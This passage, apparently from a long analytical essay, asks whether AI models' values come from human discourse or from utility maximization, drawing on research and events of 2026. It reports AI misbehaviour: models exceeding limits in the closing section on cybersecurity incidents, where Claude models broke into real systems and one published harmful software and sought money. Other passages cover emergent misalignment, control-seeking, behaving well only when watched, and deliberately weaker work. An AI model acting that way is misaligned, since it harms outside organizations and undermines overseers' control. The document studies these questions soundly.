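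But the bundles also include things that no norm connects. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century. Using an old name for a bird does not commit anyone to an outdated count of the states. This looks like the same mixture of implication and association that Wolfendale sees in a model's grasp of words. The example supports the idea that a model's values come from human discourse, but not the idea that reasons connect them.

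A defender of utility maximization can explain the bundles differently, by supposing that the network's conduct depends on one compact goal, such as benefiting the user. Reversing that goal might be the smallest change that makes the network give bad medical advice, and the reversal would then affect everything it did. Soligo and colleagues, whom Li and colleagues cite, argue that general misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment in a single task, which fits this explanation.

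Wang and colleagues found that misaligned models trained on obviously bad advice often gave absurd or satirical answers, while those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control. This variety is easier to explain as a mixture of characters than as a single reversed goal, which should lead the models to harm users consistently and skilfully.

The defender has a better reply, which accepts that characters come from text but points out that some of them are maximizers. Human writing includes descriptions of a machine that maximizes paperclips, so a model could learn to play it, and a character with that goal and enough ability would have the usual reasons to seek power. The evidence about where a model's values come from does not rule this out, but it does make it less likely that a strange goal would arise by accident, because training starts from characters that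 people have already imagined.

### Training with stated reasons

With its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tries to supply a character that human writing lacks. Marks and colleagues point out that few characters in novels are comfortable with having no lasting memory or being switched off. They describe the constitution as an attempt to create a new archetype of an AI assistant, which later training draws out.

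The document explains most of its rules, and one explanation closely resembles the persona selection model. The document warns that if Claude were taught to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this would not serve the person, Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about that person.

Training on reasons is closer to what the social theory describes than training on rules alone. To test whether the reasons affect more than the wording of a model's answers, developers could train two models on the same rules with different reasons, then give both a case that the rules do not cover. If the models decided it differently, each in line with its reasons, the reasons would have affected their decisions. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites some evidence of this kind, a finding that documents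 about a model's specification (the written account of how it should behave) can shape what it learns from later examples of good conduct.

The same paper describes the wider evidence as mixed. One team found that training on documents about a constitution improved a model's conduct in new tasks that required it to act, and that the improvement could survive later reinforcement learning. Another found that such effects tended to disappear when developers trained a model to reason, and found no clear gain in more realistic tests. A third found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when the model had to resist pressure.

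Even the favourable results concern reasons that developers selected. A model that absorbs whatever reasons its documents contain would also absorb bad ones. To satisfy the motivation claim, a model would have to be able to reject a poor argument for a rule.

### Knowing values and having them

The older argument that AI is dangerous relied partly on the difficulty of writing down human values, as in the example of the hospital AI that stopped buying anaesthetic. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had largely removed this difficulty. If we ask GPT-4 whether the hospital's plan is acceptable, its answer will identify the missing anaesthetic as a problem, and its judgments in most ordinary cases will roughly match a thoughtful person's. Developers could therefore use a model's judgments in place of a list of values.

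Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand what people want, and that the hard part was making it act on that understanding. An old slogan among them is that the genie knows but doesn't care. Barnett argued that people had once thought it hard even to specify the right values, and that this had turned out to be much easier than they expected. He did not claim that knowing values is the same as having them.

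Both sides are partly right. A developer no longer needs to list everything that matters, which weakens the arguments that depended on such a list. But emergent misalignment shows that a model's behavior can diverge widely from its knowledge. It is unlikely that training on insecure code erased GPT-4o's knowledge that crime is wrong, or that training on a little secure code restored it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the critics' argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that a system trained to imitate people need not be like them inside. For example, a police negotiator may predict a kidnapper's next demand perfectly without wanting the ransom. They expect training to produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to lead to rewarded behaviour, much as evolution gave people tastes that led them to invent ice cream and contraception. With enough of these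 drives, they think, at least one will probably have no natural limit, and the AI could always satisfy it a little better with more matter and energy.

The feature Wang and colleagues found counts somewhat against this picture, because the network used the same internal pattern for its own bad conduct as for fictional bad characters. Marks and colleagues warn that such evidence may be one-sided. Researchers most easily interpret patterns a network has reused from human text, so they may be missing the strange ones.

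### How human must safe motives be?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing shortly before he joined Anthropic, accepts that AI motives may well be alien but thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are too pessimistic. He argues that evolution could not aim people directly at spreading their genes, because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness. Language models, however, acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, so later training can use them. He also complains that people often count a model's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, without counting its good behaviour as evidence that alignment is easy.

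Carlsmith's main argument is that how exact an AI's motives must be depends on what we want it to do. If we wanted an AI to reshape the whole future according to its values, a small error in them could be disastrous. The motives of an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power can be much less exact. He compares the two cases to uses of an image classifier, which may represent cats quite differently from the way we do and still label nearly every photograph correctly. Using it to find the most catlike image possible would be riskier, because the search would exploit any small flaw in its concept of a cat.

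He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. If this AI refuses to do anything schmonesty forbids, it may still refuse to tell any lie that would help it take over. Similarly, we can trust two honest people with our money even if they disagree about a strange hypothetical case.

Such an AI would not fit the utility-maximizer picture well. It would refuse to tell a lie now even if refusing meant telling five lies later, so we would predict its behaviour badly if we assumed that it wanted to minimize lying. It would not need to meet the demands of the social theory either, because it could keep its prohibition on lying even if it could not defend the prohibition or revise it when given a good reason.

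Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a capable AI would search for a way round any prohibition, perhaps by misleading people without quite lying. Carlsmith considers this a serious problem, but he thinks it would also affect an AI with perfectly human concepts, so making an AI's motives more human would not solve it. He also worries that an AI might behave well in training because it knows people are watching. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien drives in systems more intelligent than we are, and hopes people can use less capable AIs to find a better method before anyone builds such systems.

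## What reinforcement learning adds to learning from people

An automatic check passes a correct proof whether or not anyone has thought of it before. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could therefore give a model abilities that no human text records, and the origin claim would then hold only for the model as it was when this training began. The training also uses an idea from the utility-maximizer picture, because it makes the highest-scoring outputs more likely.

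### Reward and the starting model

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability after training. The reward r(y) is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. One standard form of the training looks for the π that maximizes

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(y)] is the average reward of the new model's answers. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over those answers. It measures how far the model has moved from where it started, and β sets the price of moving. The best π multiplies each old probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales:

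π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the total of the multiplied probabilities, so dividing by it makes the new ones add up to 1. To check that nothing does better, we can solve this equation for r(y) and put the result into the objective, which becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The choice of π does not affect the first term, and the second costs nothing only when π equals π*.

Suppose a model must work out 17 × 6, and β is 0.5. A correct answer's probability is multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.39.

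| Answer | Old probability | Reward | After multiplying | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 102 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.48 | 0.65 |
| 112 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The starting model still shapes the result. The two wrong answers keep their old ratio of seven to one, so if the model picked up a common human mistake from its training text, that mistake remains its most likely one. An answer that started with zero probability still has zero probability, however large its reward. The formula has the same form as the rule for updating the weights of characters, with reward in place of evidence. But it also involves optimizing for reward, and a smaller β gives the reward more influence. At β = 0.1, the correct answer gets more than 99.9 per cent of the probability.

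If developers drop the penalty, any model that always passes the check gets the top score. Suppose two proofs of a theorem pass, one that a mathematician might write and one that nobody could follow. With the penalty, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as before reinforcement learning, so the readable proof stays far more common. Without it, the model scores the same however it divides the probability between them, so nothing in the objective favours working that people can understand.

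Even then the starting model matters in practice, because training can only reinforce answers that the model produces. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, dropped the penalty in their main comparison of training methods and gave the model eight attempts each time a problem came up. At that rate, an answer with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in 125,000 rounds. When they restored a very small penalty, the model did about as well on its first try but much worse when it had 128 tries. This is surprising because the penalty is supposed to preserve the starting model's variety. But the formula describes the best possible outcome, which a real training run may not reach.

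### Selecting abilities or creating them

DeepSeek made this kind of training famous with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without training on worked examples in between. Many people believed that such models develop new ways of reasoning, such as reflecting on their own work and refining it. Yue and colleagues tested this belief.

They compared models before and after the training, and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will almost always fail on a single attempt, but has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

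| Problems | One try, before | One try, after | 256 tries, before | 256 tries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| New, from the same collection | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| A separate test, MATH500 | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

Training made the model far more reliable but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. On 30 questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, given enough attempts, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. The researchers read the starting model's working for the hardest school-level problems it had got right and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25, so lucky guesses do not explain the difference. The pattern was the same in coding, where a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck. In one batch of coding problems, though,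 the trained model solved one that its starting model had not.

They conclude that this training selects among abilities the base model already has. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's written solutions raised its success rate no matter how many attempts it was allowed. The origin claim fits both findings well, since the new abilities came from text, though a machine wrote it.

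The distinction between selecting and creating becomes less clear as problems get longer. If a solution takes 100 steps and a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it will complete the whole solution about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99 per cent a step, it will succeed more than a third of the time. The model could already do every step before training, but nobody could have got the whole solution from it in a practical number of attempts. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would eventually solve any problem given an astronomical number of attempts, so an ability can only count as "already there" if the model can show it in a practical number of attempts.

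Later evidence has not settled the matter. *Echo Chamber*, which Yue and colleagues cite, describes reinforcement learning as amplifying behaviour from pretraining. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if the training follows a curriculum. The order of problems might matter because a model that never solves a 100-step problem gets no reward and learns nothing from it, but practice on 10-step problems could make each step reliable enough for the model to start solving the long ones. Yue and colleagues mostly trained small models for a few hundred rounds, so their results are a poor guide to the limits of much longer training.

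### Working that reads like a conversation

If reasoning is fundamentally a social practice, training a model only to get correct answers might still lead it to produce reasoning that resembles an argument between people. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, looked for this pattern in the reasoning that models wrote for 8,262 problems. Another AI model marked the places where the reasoning resembled a conversation. Questions followed by answers appeared more often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in that of DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without the reasoning training, by about 35 percentage points. Changes of perspective were also more common, by 21 points. Both comparisons control for the greater length of R1's reasoning. On one chemistry problem, R1's reasoning included the objection that a molecule was "not benzene", while V3's contained no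 self-corrections and ended with a wrong number.

The researchers then trained a small base model on a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. From 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, it could make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They rewarded only correct answers and a fixed layout. Self-questioning and disagreement became more common as accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent. By the 120th step of training, the model's reasoning contained two distinct voices that referred to themselves as "we".

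Two further experiments suggest that the conversational style helps. In a model derived from R1, strengthening one internal feature linked to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", raised accuracy on the puzzle from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent. The researchers also trained some models on dialogues before reinforcement learning, and others on monologues about the same problems. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, a Llama model trained first on dialogues solved 40 per cent of the puzzles, against about 18 per cent for one trained first on monologues.

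A follower of Brandom can say that we should expect the two voices if reasoning works by giving and asking for reasons. A decision theorist can say that arguing with oneself is a good search technique, which reinforcement learning favored because it finds answers. The base model was trained on many human arguments, so either explanation would predict the result. It would help to pretrain a model on text without dialogue and see whether the two voices still appeared.

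The likeness to conversation is also fairly weak. The marking scheme counts "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives, but people write this when they are working alone. Kim and colleagues' sample monologue goes straight to its answer, so the dialogues may have helped because they contained failed attempts and corrections rather than because they had two speakers. R1 reconciled conflicting ideas more often than V3, but reconciliation hardly increased while the small model was training. Kim and colleagues suggest that its approaches competed instead of combining. This is closer to trying one approach after another than to the way Brandom's chemists revise their concept of an acid.

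### Can reward teach validity?

The labrador arguments support Wolfendale's conjecture that writing out its reasoning helps a model separate implication from association. On his blog, deontologistics, he adds that reinforcement learning may strengthen this separation inside the model itself. The labrador experiment did not compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, so it does not test that idea.

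There is some reason to think he is right. In a long calculation, a step that only sounds right will usually lead to a wrong answer, which earns no reward. But checking only the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Yue and colleagues read the trained model's correct answers to the hardest competition questions it had solved. For two of the six questions, they found no valid reasoning behind any of the correct answers. Training on such answers would also reinforce the mistakes in them.

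The conjecture is most plausible for models that train with a proof checker, because the checker examines every step. Researchers could test this by giving the labrador arguments to the same model before and after such training and having it answer without writing out any reasoning. If the model became better at rejecting invalid arguments with true conclusions, training would have built the separation into its weights.

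### Learning without human data

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, make the strongest case against the origin claim. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems will come to learn mainly from their own experience, and that human data will matter much less. Their best examples are game-playing systems. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver helped to build, learned Go from the rules and from games against itself, not from human games or the recorded discourse of Go players, and became stronger than any human player.

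Yue and colleagues explain why learning from nothing, which worked for Go, is hard to repeat with language. A Go board has 361 points, so there are fewer than 10²⁶ ways to choose ten moves. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ ways to write ten tokens, and nearly all of them are nonsense. A model that started from nothing would almost never earn a reward, whereas a pretrained model makes sensible attempts from the beginning. They add that pretraining may keep the model from exploring anything very different. Self-play also provides an opponent of equal strength, so even a player that moves at random wins about half its games and can learn from them at once. A program that submits random text to a proof checker would have almost no successes to learn from.

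People also supply the tests. They invented the rules of Go, wrote the proof checkers, and decided which logical steps those programs accept. The Aeon essay similarly argues that the success of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, depended on how scientists had set up the problem. AlphaZero, a later relative of AlphaGo Zero, could beat any human at chess, but Wolfendale remarks that it would never think of flipping the board or bribing a judge. He means that it could not reconsider what problem it was solving.

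In many fields, the test of an idea comes too late to be used for training. Dwarkesh Patel, introducing his interview *Michael Nielsen*, gives the example of Aristarchus, who proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun. His theory implied that the stars should shift slightly in the sky over the year, but nobody measured this until 1838. People had good reasons to accept the idea long before then, but no automatic check could have rewarded it. Silver and Sutton's case is therefore strongest where an agent can act and soon see what happens.

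Their examples show that a system can gain a narrow skill without human discourse. Today's general-purpose models all begin with pretraining, so for general ability the evidence still favours the origin claim, but only as an account of where models start. Learning from human text lets a model make its first usable attempts, and reinforcement learning can then help it produce answers that no person has written.

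### The mathematics of 2026

Wolfendale argues that nobody can discover mathematics by brute force, meaning an exhaustive search through fixed possibilities. He starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which imply that a program given a consistent list of axioms and rules will never prove some truths about whole numbers, even if it runs forever. He concludes that mathematicians keep needing new concepts. For example, anyone who understands whole numbers, addition and powers can understand Fermat's Last Theorem, but Andrew Wiles's proof of it needs elliptic curves and modular forms.

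Gödel's theorems limit human mathematicians who work from fixed axioms as much as they limit machines, and they do not determine how hard a particular problem is. A program that listed every possible proof in order of length would eventually prove any provable theorem, but it would take far too long. To weigh the results of 2026 against Wolfendale's claim, we therefore have to ask how the models found them.

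The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. It says that if such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, it never sends two distant points to the same place either. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions in a casual post on X, as Monash Lens recounts in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample.

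The mathematician Terence Tao discusses the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can confirm in a few minutes. Finding it is harder, because about 1,300 equations have to hold at once and each of the map's three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks brute force would be highly unlikely to succeed.

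An explanation came only afterwards. The polynomial (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic one in three ways, because any of its three factors can be the linear one. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. But if the linear factor shares no root with the quadratic, a small change to either cannot make it unclear which is which. Tao shows that restricting this operation to a carefully chosen three-dimensional space gives essentially the map that Fable helped to find, though he still lacks a fully satisfying geometric reason for one step. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI offered no explanation, and mathematicians supplied much of the understanding. In Brandom's terms, though, anyone who does the arithmetic is entitled to the result without having to trust the model.

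A counterexample might still be found by luck, but a long proof is less likely to be. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. For a two-by-two table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table, each has more than six billion terms. Mathematicians know a shortcut for the determinant. The proofs establish that the permanent has no such shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains. An internal Claude model wrote Anthropic's 70-page paper. According to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, OpenAI published about six hours later and took a partly different approach.

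The Czech report *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (Root.cz, 2026) adds that many of the new results share a framework, which it describes as a new general tool, from the geometry of tensors (tables of numbers with more than two dimensions). The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in response that, for the first time, he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away. P ≠ NP is the more famous conjecture that some problems are harder to solve than their solutions are to check.

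Another result looks more like recombination. In 2011 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured a limit on how much faster quantum computers could be at certain problems, and a team using Claude Fable 5.2 has proved it. According to 72news.ru (2026), Stanford researchers who expanded the proof said it wove known ideas together in a completely new and more complicated way. Most human proofs would also fit that description. These cases are not isolated. Earlier in the year, Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* listed ten more open problems that an internal OpenAI model had solved.

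None of this contradicts Wolfendale's claim about brute force, because the models used what they had learned about which ideas are worth trying instead of searching exhaustively. He suspects that there is a computational process of mathematical discovery, though not a purely deductive one. The results count against a stronger claim in the Aeon essay, that people must do the hard work of marking out where to search before AI can do the easy work of searching. Valiant posed the question in 1979, but for 47 years nobody could say where to find the answer.

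### Agents that don't need to trust each other

NDTV reports that in September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude had written largely on its own in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes the work as that of dozens of agents under one researcher. The agents translated and completed mathematics that people had already worked out, so the project supports the origin claim.

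It supports a social view of intelligence less than it might seem to. Many agents together did what one could not easily have done alone, but a proof checker removes much of what makes a community of reasoners necessary on Brandom's account. When Ada says that a mushroom is a chanterelle, Cora relies on Ada's experience and has to reconsider if Ben objects. An agent can use another agent's lemma once the checker has accepted it, regardless of the other agent's record. However, the checker cannot determine whether a formal statement captures what mathematicians meant by the original, so someone still has to understand both.

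### Research without a quick check

In much research, ideas cannot be checked as quickly as a proof. Testing a new method of training AI, for example, takes slow and expensive experiments, so a model would get far fewer attempts at inventing one than at writing a proof. If the small number of attempts is the main obstacle, faster and cheaper experiments should bring rapid progress. Wolfendale thinks a wise reasoner also replaces bad questions with better ones. If rewarding models for passing checks does not teach them to do this, they will probably keep reusing old ideas even when experiments cost almost nothing.

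The Aeon essay argues that no amount of computing removes the difference between producing solutions and judging them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards depends on that difference because it uses easily automated judgments to train a model in the harder task of producing answers. When no program can judge the answers, a model has to learn how to judge them from people or from its own long experience.

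## Whether models have stable preferences and pursue goals

Rewarding a model for correct proofs makes correct proofs more likely, but it doesn't necessarily make the model want anything. The utility-maximizer picture predicts that more capable models will have more coherent preferences and will pursue the same goals in every setting. Researchers can test for coherence by asking models to choose between outcomes, but they have to observe what models do to test for goals.

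### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question in both orders and calculated the percentage of times the model chose each outcome.

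They then looked for utilities that would explain these percentages. Their method, called a Thurstonian model, assumes that the utility of an outcome x varies a little each time the question comes up, around an average μ(x) and with a spread σ(x). The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

The function Φ, which comes from the bell curve, turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 0.5 gives 69 per cent and a gap of 1 gives 84 per cent.

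Suppose a model chooses the fall in poverty over the discovery of a new species 84 per cent of the time, and the new species over the kayak 69 per cent of the time. For simplicity, let the square root equal 1 for every pair. If the kayak has a utility of 0, the new species must have a utility of 0.5 and the fall in poverty 1.5. The predicted probability that the model chooses the fall in poverty over the kayak is then 93 per cent. If it usually chooses the kayak instead, its preferences form a circle, and no utilities can fit them, whatever the spreads.

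Three outcomes are too few for a serious test. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, which the method models with only two numbers per outcome. The researchers fitted the utilities to some pairs and checked whether those utilities predicted which outcome the model chose more often in other pairs.

The predictions became more accurate as models became more capable. Preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes were circular less than 1 per cent of the time in the largest models, compared with 25 per cent for a model that chose at random. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

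Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have their own value systems, including some disturbing values. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Another of their results fits the utility-maximizer picture less well. When models chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, the larger models discounted the future as people tend to, steeply at first and then more gently. Someone who discounts this way might take $1,000 today over $1,200 in a month, but prefer $1,200 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12. If she were due the $1,000 in 12 months, a trader could charge her to switch to the $1,200, then charge her again a year later to switch back. In this respect, the more capable models resembled people more closely but were not more coherent.

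### When the question changes

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether GPT-4o really values lives differently by country. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose the neutral answer for every pair of countries on a five-point scale.

A forced choice can make a tie-breaking habit look like a ranking. But that habit should stop determining the choice once one option saves more lives, so it does not easily explain an exchange rate of ten to one. The result also comes from only one model and one set of outcomes.

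Khan and colleagues found that five models gave unstable answers to ordinary opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's ranking hardly changed when they translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions in the middle of programming work. Khan and colleagues mostly changed how a model could answer, while Mazeika and colleagues kept the choice between two options and changed the wording around it.

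Forced choices also hide the gaps in preferences that Elliott Thornley described. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the repeated "A" as indifference and count it as a tie. But Thornley's owner of the Fabergé egg might answer the same way. The researchers did not report raising the sum slightly, such as to $3,001, to tell a gap from indifference. Since the method counts both as ties, a good fit does not show that a model's preferences are complete.

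### Preferences that cost something

A model can say which outcome it prefers without having to act on that preference. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) therefore made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and circularity. But some models strongly favoured options in a particular position, whatever their content. Excluding those models changed the correlation to −0.60. For tasks from paid occupations, the same exclusion left 13 models and the correlation weakened to −0.25, which could easily be chance. Part of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore come from weak models that chose with little regard to what the options were.

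The preferences were often unexpected. Models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and they preferred explaining a concept to recommending a product. They most liked "leisure" questions, which the researchers made by letting models write about anything and then devising questions that would produce similar text. The researchers argue that developers did not aim for such preferences. But leisure questions are designed to produce text that models already tend to write, so choosing them may reflect that tendency rather than a separate desire. Without base models for comparison, the researchers could not tell which stage of training produced the preferences.

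Other recent work suggests that the results depend heavily on the kind of question asked. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty describe their later actions much better than the preferences they state. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models for numbers, such as how much a person would pay for each of two items and what payment would make her indifferent to swapping them. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. The models were judging on someone else's behalf, so this is weak evidence about their own preferences, but it suggests that a consistent ranking does not guarantee consistent prices.

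### Does the ranking motivate the model?

A maximizer should work harder for an outcome it values more, if it believes its work will bring the outcome about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first repeated the utility fitting, and the resulting utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices in pairs left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would supposedly fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

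Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better, because urging them to try hard produced entries that won 76.8 per cent of the time. Some outcomes did affect their work. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no outcome attached.

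A defender of the utility-maximizer picture could say that the models did not believe the sponsor was real. The results for harmful outcomes do not rule this out, because training may have taught models to do worse work whenever they see harmful language, even if they think the situation is invented. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most capable models. They cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. These preferences therefore seem to influence some decisions without serving as a general motive.

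A utility function that fits a model's choices well is also compatible with the social theory. A conscientious judge who applies the same law in every case will rank possible penalties consistently, and an economist could fit a utility function to her choices. The function would summarize her rulings but leave out her reasons. To find out whether a model responds to reasons, researchers would have to give it a good argument against one of its rankings and a bad argument against another, then repeat the questions later in the conversation.

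The ranking may also belong to a character the model is playing. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians and fitted a separate utility function to each. The utilities it expressed as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those it expressed as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those it expressed as Donald Trump. A model can therefore produce very different preferences on request, and the ones it expresses as an assistant could be those of another character. The model could still have preferences of its own, just as an actor can play both Sanders and Trump and still have his own aims.

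### Consistently wrong or merely inconsistent

A model that competently pursues the wrong goal should keep failing in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether models fail in this way by giving them the same task many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right number of tablets for a patient is 10, and three models each answer the question many times.

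| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 12 or 16, equally often | 14 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| 6 or 14, equally often | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. For multiple-choice questions they used a related formula that works with probabilities.

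They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the open Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. A model's longer attempts at the same question were also considerably more incoherent than its shorter ones, although about equally accurate, so the rise was not only because hard questions take longer.

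Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as incoherent or more so on the hardest ones, though the results were noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right target before they could reach it reliably.

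These results make it less likely that models' ordinary failures come from a hidden goal. But incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while a model becomes more consistent. If training reduces squared bias from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, incoherence rises from 20 to 50 per cent even though variance has halved. Averaging many answers reduces variance, as Hägele and colleagues found with o4-mini, so developers may be able to remove some of the incoherence. This is harder when an agent acts in the world and cannot undo its mistakes.

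Bias and variance also do not correspond neatly to having and lacking a goal. A student who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give the same wrong answer every time without wanting anything. A burglar might try the door one night and the window the next, with the same goal. The researchers also chose tasks with clear right answers, for which they thought training had rewarded the right thing. They worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, bias will come to dominate as models improve.

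### The incidents of 2026

More recent models can pursue one task for much longer. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and examined the models' conduct in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. They worked for about 10 to 34 hours.

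In its own assessment, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. It arranged for the evaluator METR to carry out an independent assessment. The models might have been pursuing a final goal of their own, following an overlearned habit of finishing tasks, or playing the role of a contestant who treats everything within reach as part of the game.

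Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It published harmful software that real machines installed, and along the way it looked for money to pay for something it needed. Nobody had given it a financial aim, so its search for money is the kind of behaviour instrumental convergence predicts. The search is not evidence of a separate final goal, because the money was a means of completing the exercise.

The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, which fits the role of a contestant. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly recognized only about 1 per cent as real. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model mention this possibility more often but did not change what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that they were real stopped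 it from using its original route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative. If its belief in the simulation had been guiding it, weakening that belief should have changed its behaviour more.

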